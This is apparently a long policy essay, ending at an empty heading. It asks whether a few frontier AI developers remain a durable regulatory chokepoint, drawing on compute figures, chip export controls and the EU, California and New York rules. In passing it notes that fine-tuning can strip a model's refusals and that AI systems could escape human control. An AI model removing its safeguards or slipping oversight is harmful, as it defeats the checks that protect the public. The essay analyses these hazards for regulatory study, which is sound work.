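# Whether a few frontier AI developers remain a durable regulatory chokepoint

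## What does it mean to treat frontier developers as a regulatory chokepoint?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Several governments have written AI laws that create a developer-focused regime, in which the main duties fall on those who train models rather than those who use them. The reasoning is that frontier developers form a chokepoint, a small set of actors through whom a hazard must pass, so rules on them reach the hazard. The main hazards in this debate are AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control.

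If frontier developers are a chokepoint, a government can supervise a few firms and leave almost everyone else alone. Otherwise, the same rules burden those firms while the hazard comes from elsewhere.

### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. During training, the developer shows the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The model's abilities are learned this way and stored in the weights, rather than written by hand. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model, so much of the argument about chokepoints is about who has that file.

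The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, which gives it its general knowledge. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The developer then combines the model with other software (a chat window, web search, filters), releases the product and keeps updating it.

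The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure common in debates on regulation, would keep about 10,000 of those chips busy for a year. Operations cost money, so a high count points to a developer with a large budget, and a regulator can ask for an estimate before training starts. The FLOP count is a less reliable guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithmic efficiency improves, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

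Along the way, the developer adds safeguards that make the model harder to misuse. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to decline harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and watch for abuse. How well these safeguards work depends heavily on how the model is released. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or an authorised host, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can tighten a filter or cut off a customer at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

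A downstream developer often stands between the frontier developer and the final user, fine-tuning, combining or building on models that another company trained. This can be cheap. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and that improvements made after pre-training could help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Some of a model's capabilities may therefore come from people who have never trained a large model.

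### Where a regulator can act

Most of the duties that governments now discuss appear in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposes intervention at every stage of a model's life. Before training, a regulator can require developers to give notice of a planned run, forecast the model's abilities from small-scale versions, and protect the weights against theft. During training, it can require tests on checkpoints, the copies that developers save part-way through. Before release, it can require evaluations for dangerous capabilities, outside testers with proper access, and a release decision that depends on the results and may be not to deploy. After release, it can ask for repeat tests (every three months, for instance), incident reports, and the ability to withdraw the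 model at short notice, which assumes a closed model.

The same paper covers enforcement options ranging from voluntary certification through fines to a licence for deploying a model and perhaps another for developing one. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities and thought that requiring them for 2023 models could be excessive.

### The original case

Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier" more narrowly than the sense above. They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Some of them would have preferred to define it by novelty, as work that goes beyond what existing models can do. The two definitions cover the same models only while the newest models are also the dangerous ones.

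Their argument starts from the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more compute, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do. Users also find new abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers. Rules that cover only sensitive sectors such as hospitals or power stations would miss a dangerous ability that surfaces elsewhere. Safeguards are also fallible, because people keep finding prompts that get around them and because the same skill serves good and bad ends. Capabilities also spread, since the most advanced models in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse a model than to create one.

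The case for acting early and at the source is that dangerous capabilities appear first in a few expensive models, which their developers can test and restrict, and are much harder to control once they have spread. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) make the same case for Britain in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, adding that developers can do things that users can't, such as change the training data or teach a model to refuse.

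The argument is weakest on how models spread, where the paper's own evidence is mixed. DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and made their version public. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned LLaMa on the outputs of an OpenAI model for less than $600 to try to recreate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that the method fell short of the larger model. Rules on a handful of companies deal well with a large rival such as DeepMind, which any such regime would cover. They could also have made a leak like Meta's less likely, but could have done little about it afterwards.

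Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their regime relies in part on highly capable models staying expensive to build. If "millions of actors rather than a handful" could build them, they wrote, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses they could no longer stop.

### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, saw the white paper before its release and thought the whole approach mistaken. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He therefore argues that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow, supervised service. But people inside the company would still have the full model. If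 AI becomes very powerful, that would be an enormous advantage, and everyone else who cares about money or power would have a strong reason to get one too.

Howard argues that people denied access to a frontier model could train their own for around $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. They could also steal one through bribery or blackmail, since a model's weights are just numbers and easy to copy. Limits on training compute would also fail, in his view, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers, and stopping them would require surveillance of personal machines. He proposes regulating use instead, by making people liable for harm they do with AI and requiring anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. Open models, he adds, should help the many defenders find and fix weaknesses.

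There are two claims here. The first is a prediction that the chokepoint will leak, which bears on whether one exists. Its argument from theft is stronger than its argument from price, because someone who can pay for a training run may still lack the chips and the people to carry it out. The second claim is that a chokepoint that held would be dangerous because it would concentrate power in a few firms. Anderljung and colleagues list this danger among their own worries, and it is a serious reason not to want a chokepoint, but it has no bearing on whether one exists.

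Howard's argument is least convincing when he claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Developers use their models internally before release, so development and use overlap. He also overstates the choice between regulating development and regulating use. Ritchie and colleagues point to medicines, where the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe enough and the doctor must still prescribe it properly.

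### Four conditions

The chokepoint assumption combines four claims, which are easier to test separately. All four must be true for rules on frontier developers to reach a hazard.

1. The developers are few. This fails if, say, training becomes so cheap that a regulator faces thousands of laboratories.
2. The law can reach them. This fails if a company leaves a small country's market to avoid its rules, and people there get hold of the model anyway.
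3. They can change the hazard by what they do. This fails if a developer trains its model to decline requests for malware and a user fine-tunes that training away.
4. Nobody else can supply the same capability. This fails if a company outside the regime publishes the weights of a model that is just as capable.

It is easy to confuse having few frontier developers with having no substitutes for their models. Three companies might lead the field while thirty others, slightly behind, have models good enough for a particular attack. A government could try to police all of them, as governments police millions of drivers, but it would no longer have a chokepoint.

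Legal reach varies by country. Ritchie and colleagues worry that Britain's market is small enough for companies to leave, whereas the European Union's probably is not. Most other states have even less leverage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how nearly every country apart from the United States and China gets its frontier AI through interfaces and cloud services, on terms set by foreign firms and governments. Even a government with frontier developers at home has no direct control over those abroad, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025.

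### Why "durable" adds a clock

All four conditions can hold when a capability first appears and fail two years later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why. Some harms depend on a fixed level of capability. Once a model can reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability, or guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon, much of the damage is already possible, and a better model adds less. Meanwhile, chips and methods improve, so the same modest budget buys a more capable model each year, and small developers may eventually reach that level too.

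A dangerous capability can spread to other developers while the leading companies keep their lead, because those that can keep raising their spending may continue to have capabilities that nobody else has. A regulator concerned about a particular hazard therefore needs to know whether the capability behind it will stay with a few companies, rather than whether the frontier will.

The relevant quantity is the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open-weight model (or a named rival) reaching it. If the lag held steady at twelve months, the leaders would always be a year ahead, but they would lose exclusive control of each new capability within a year. Rules on the leaders would therefore give society an adaptation window, the time to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Twelve months would be ample for a precaution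 that takes six weeks but far too short for one that takes five years.

The answer can therefore differ between hazards. In cyber security, defenders can use the same capability to find and repair flaws, and Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a dangerous model to the way researchers keep quiet about a vulnerability until the affected company has a patch ready. Even a short lead could help a lot, as long as defenders get access during it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall.

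A short lead helps less against biological misuse, because there is no quick fix and one successful attack could be catastrophic. But an attacker needs materials and laboratory work as well as instructions, so governments can also intervene elsewhere, for example through companies that synthesise DNA to order and can screen what their customers request. It is hard to assess how much these material barriers still hinder attackers.

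Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, can begin inside the developer before a model is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect any dangerous properties to arise while a model is still in training, and they would regulate the company as a whole, including its defences against sabotage by insiders. Rules on developers have their best chance of working here because the hazard is inside the regulated firm. Openly available copies of older models matter less, unless the danger starts at a fixed level of capability. In that case, each developer that later reaches that level runs the risk again, with whatever precautions it chooses.

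## Why are frontier developers few, and will they stay few?

Few companies can afford the chips, electricity and skilled people that a frontier model requires, and the largest training runs have grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Elon Musk's xAI used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or nearly fourfold a year.

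The table lists some of Epoch's estimates and how reliable Epoch considers each one. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model (developer) | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 139.3 |
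| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 145.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Unknown | – | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Unknown | – | 149.9 |

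There may be no public estimate of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026, so a government that sets its threshold in FLOP depends on what developers tell it.

The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had shifted effort to post-training. But OpenAI's spending on research and development compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a newcomer has to pay for failed experiments as well as for the model it releases.

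### Money, power, people and data

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips cost around $6.4 billion and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts. American frontier developers will soon have sites that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Investors have been far more willing to fund such sites in the United States, where private AI investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China (Fortune, 2026). These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because state funds also back Chinese developers.

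A company with the money may still wait years for electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, built a financial model of data centres and found that the wait for power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. China has the advantage in power supply. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's spare generating capacity has never dropped below 80%, twice what it needs, while the American grid has been underfunded for decades.

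Leading developers have an advantage in hiring talent, though a smaller one than before. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what they would earn at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. But the share of top AI researchers who work in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, according to an analysis that TIME cites.

Data is probably the weakest barrier, since anyone can collect text from the public web. But developers now also need environments in which a model can practise tasks and learn from its mistakes. These are harder to copy than web text, and running them adds to the compute developers need.

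### How many there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. On Epoch's scores for late 2025, only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had models within five points of Gemini 3 Pro. Widening the cut-off to seven points adds xAI, and widening it to ten adds Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, for a total of at least seven.

There is no official list for the end of 2026, but a rough count gives a similar number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify on almost any definition, and xAI and Meta on a slightly looser one. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and writes about AI risk, refers to six leading Chinese AI companies and estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Adding all six would make eleven. A much lower bar gives much larger numbers. The Next Web reports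 that American companies produced 50 "notable" models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30.

A regulator could supervise either three or eleven developers. But some of the eleven answer to a different government, so a country that wants to cover every developer with a nearly equivalent model reaches the limits of its jurisdiction well before it runs short of inspectors.

### How the followers got there

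Fast followers are the main evidence against the idea that frontier developers are a small, stable group. Several companies have reached or come close to the frontier in very different ways.

xAI did it with money. Musk founded the company in 2023, and less than two years later it released Grok 3, which took about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 on Epoch's estimate. The results were good but not proportionate. Grok 3 scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1, which had used roughly one ninetieth of the compute. Grok 4 then scored slightly above the best models that OpenAI and Google had released by June 2025, until GPT-5 overtook it in August. A rich newcomer could therefore reach the front in a little over two years, even while using its compute inefficiently.

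Moonshot, an Alibaba-backed company in Beijing whose founder used to work at Google and Meta, managed with far less. It released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It rents its computing power, mostly from overseas providers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that K2 beat American rivals on some coding and science tests but ran so slowly that Moonshot publicly acknowledged the complaints. Getting enough chips to train a good model is easier than getting enough to serve it to millions of people.

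Z.ai, also called Zhipu, was founded in 2019. The US government put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. It released GLM-4.5 that summer and GLM-5.4 in November 2026. It has received $1.5 billion from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state funds, according to *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. Eight Nvidia H20 chips are enough to run GLM-4.5, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Training it took much more computing power. Epoch estimates 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have kept eight A100 chips busy for more than 50 years. The opinion piece confuses running the model with training it when it argues that Z.ai's success proves chip restrictions don't work, partly because GLM-4.5 needs only eight chips.

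Xiaomi came to language models from making phones and cars. It released MiMo-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights, in April 2025, and MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion weights, that December. A company with a large existing business can pay to enter the field without first persuading investors that models will make money.

The nearest Western equivalent is Meta, although it is a returning competitor rather than a new one. It was the best-known American champion of open-weight models in 2024, fell behind, and then spent heavily on hiring. According to one of Reuters' anonymous sources, by late 2026 Moonshot was training on the outputs of Meta's latest models, so Moonshot presumably thought them worth copying. Mistral, a French start-up also founded in 2023, shows how hard it is to reach the frontier with less money. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, when the leaders were above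 146.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with so much less compute can make up the difference by being more efficient. Its test is whether a method helps the poorer company more than the richer one, since a method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

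Poorer developers could try to invent better methods. Scarcity does encourage efficient ideas, and DeepSeek has had several. But testing an idea takes compute, some ideas help most in very large training runs, and the richest companies can hire the best people. Epoch therefore expects the richer developers to innovate faster, if anything.

Followers could copy the leaders. Several developers built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months, long before the full public reproduction. But a follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their weights. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend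 much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying can't replace research.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the only method that Epoch thinks clearly favours poorer developers. It might reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Epoch concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it acknowledges its evidence is limited and a breakthrough could change that conclusion. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

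This is a good argument about which developers can lead, but it is much less reassuring about the rest, because developers at this disadvantage have still stayed within months of the frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 19 points higher because methods had improved so much since GPT-4. A company can therefore supply a model good enough for misuse without ever catching the leader.

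### Chips as a deeper chokepoint

Fewer companies make advanced AI chips than make advanced AI models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines needed to make them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast stacked memory that few companies can produce in quantity.

The United States has used this to restrict China's access at several points. Since 2019 it and the Dutch government have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 to China. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, extended licensing to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, a requirement it restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements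 for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. But in January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on the H200, a more capable chip than the H100. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. Beijing then told Chinese companies to hold off buying the chip.

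These controls applied to chips but not to their use, so Chinese developers rented chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers there and fly home with it. Renting of this kind was legal and had become Chinese companies' largest source of American computing power.

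A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 750 H100s, which at full rated speed would take about two months to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and 21 years to complete one the size of Grok 4's.

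The rule covers some obvious workarounds. Linked data centres that share a workload count as one, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers renting chips to train a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exemption for American companies. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. But the rule requires licences rather than imposing a ban, so its effect will depend on how many the bureau grants.

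Reuters reported the first signs of an effect a week after the rule began. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so, and one source said the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027.

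These are forecasts by anonymous insiders, and the rule can't explain all of the delay. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, but the company has been looking for more computing power in Europe. Developers' exposure to the rule also varies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

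Even so, a delay of six months or a year is significant, and it affects companies that American rules on developers can't reach. Chip controls can slow Moonshot down, but they don't make it test a model for dangerous capabilities or keep the weights private. The bureau could in principle require either as a condition of a licence, but its stated purpose in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* is to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

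### Huawei and decentralised training

The chip chokepoint would fail if China could make enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The difference in computing power is much larger because Huawei's best chip is only about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

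Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, by which a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

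Huawei's chips can still matter to a single developer. At full rated speed, the Horinger site would need about ten weeks to perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4. In practice it would take much longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them. That may be changing. China's Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's plausibility as an open question. DeepSeek plans to buy Huawei chips for a site of about one gigawatt, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip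 order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Decentralised training would avoid large data centres by spreading a run over computers in many places, much as Howard imagined volunteers doing with gaming machines. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange their results, and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Developers can reduce the problem by letting each group of chips work alone for longer before sharing results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The run showed that the method works, but it was far below frontier scale. DeepSeek-R1 took more than 60 times as much computation,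 and Grok 4 about 8,000 times as much.

### Does the United States have 16 times China's computing power?

80,000 Hours doesn't explain where this ratio comes from, and most other estimates are lower. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites a 2025 Epoch estimate that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, a ratio of 7.5. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five. It also reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute 60% more expensive for them. Together, these two figures would imply a ratio of about six.

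The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. A cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is Chinese by use but not by location. The American lead is larger by production than by either of those measures, at about 50 to 1 according to 80,000 Hours. The date also matters, since Nvidia's output has grown so fast that the ratio could have doubled in a year if most of the new chips went to American companies. A ratio between five and eight is better supported for 2025. Sixteen may be right for late 2026, but it needs a published method before anyone bases an argument on it.

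National chip totals are a poor guide to the number of frontier developers, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. If China gave most of its chips to one developer, that company could carry out a much larger training run even if the ratio between the two countries' totals stayed the same.

### What would change the number

Easier access to chips would add developers fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Generous licensing of overseas data centres would have a similar effect. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would too, though more slowly. Triolo expects to learn in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. A large gain in algorithmic efficiency would also help newcomers, unless it helped the leaders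 just as much.

The number of frontier developers would shrink if the largest training runs kept growing faster than most companies' budgets, or if investors stopped funding unprofitable developers. AI itself could also shrink the number. Epoch points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. The benefit is modest so far, but if it grows, the leaders could widen their lead even without buying a larger share of the chips.

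## Whom do the present laws catch, and whom do they miss?

The main laws on frontier AI place duties on whoever trains a certain kind of model, defined mostly by training compute, rather than on named companies. The European Union's main threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup>. Chinese developers' largest models exceed the EU threshold but not the state ones.

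### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Under the lower tier, anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. INTELLECT-1, the model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, would fall just short of that threshold.

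The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", broadly those that are among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong here if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

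The Commission can also place a model that falls below the compute threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Act lists the factors to consider, such as benchmark results, the number of weights and how many businesses in the EU use the model. This power allows the Commission to cover developers who reach high capability with little compute, but officials must first notice the model, and they may do so only after the developer has published the weights.

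The exemption for open-source models is narrow. It removes the lower tier's duties to provide documentation and to inform downstream companies, but developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the guidelines exclude licences limited to research or non-commercial use.

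Under the guidelines, a downstream developer also becomes responsible for a model that someone else trained if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. In either case, its duties cover only the modification.

Very little fine-tuning comes near the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. For an original model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of DeepSeek-R1's training. Because the threshold is relative, a company can use more compute to modify a large model than a small one before it takes on any duties.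 Using 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> would make the company a provider, but using the same amount on a frontier model wouldn't.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

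### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the threshold to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023.

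A company that trains such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report such a risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

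Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these large developers, so a smaller start-up that trained a model above the compute line would have legal duties but face no fine for breaking them.

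New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, and the act now largely uses California's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

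Developers covered by the California and New York laws still make the final decision about releasing a model. They need no licence or other official approval, as long as they publish and report what the law requires. California's attorney general has been able to enforce the state's law only since January 2026, and the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August. New York's law takes effect in 2027.

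### Five cases

The table shows how the rules apply to five kinds of company. It covers only the duties of model developers, and leaves out the duties some of these companies also have as sellers of finished products.

| Company | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading American developer with a closed model | Both tiers | All duties, if it has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
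| Moonshot with Kimi K3 | Both tiers if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Otherwise the lower tier, reduced if its licence qualifies as open-source | Probably none |
| A small laboratory with a capable model trained on 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Lower tier, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
| A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model | None, unless it uses more than a third of the original compute | None, unless it uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP itself |
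| A host that serves someone else's weights | Usually none | None |

Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute would put the model below California's threshold for frontier models. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any other model it had trained was above the threshold, but it would have to publish a report on a new model only if that model was a frontier model. A state might therefore have to ask OpenAI for its compute figures before it could tell whether the company was required to publish a report on GPT-5.

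Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a harder case. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary in The Wire China from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and that within a day of its release on 16 July 2026 it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for website coding. But ChinaTalk reports that, on Epoch's estimates in October 2026, no released Chinese model had passed California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Moonshot would therefore have no duties in California, even though its model beat the best of a fully regulated company on at least one measure. Kimi K3 could fall on either side of the European threshold, and only Moonshot knows exactly how much compute it used.

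The small laboratory is in a similar position, with less doubt about the numbers. The two state laws do not cover it, however capable its model is. Europe can designate the laboratory's model, which is the only way any of these laws lets a regulator respond to what a cheap model can do.

The last two rows cover companies between the developer and the public. A fine-tuner can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make it responsible for the model. A host can watch for abuse and cut off customers, but these laws give it no developer duties because it trained nothing. Europe has one exception. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, the guidelines treat any company, including a host, that builds the model into a product for sale there as the model's provider.

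### Developers abroad

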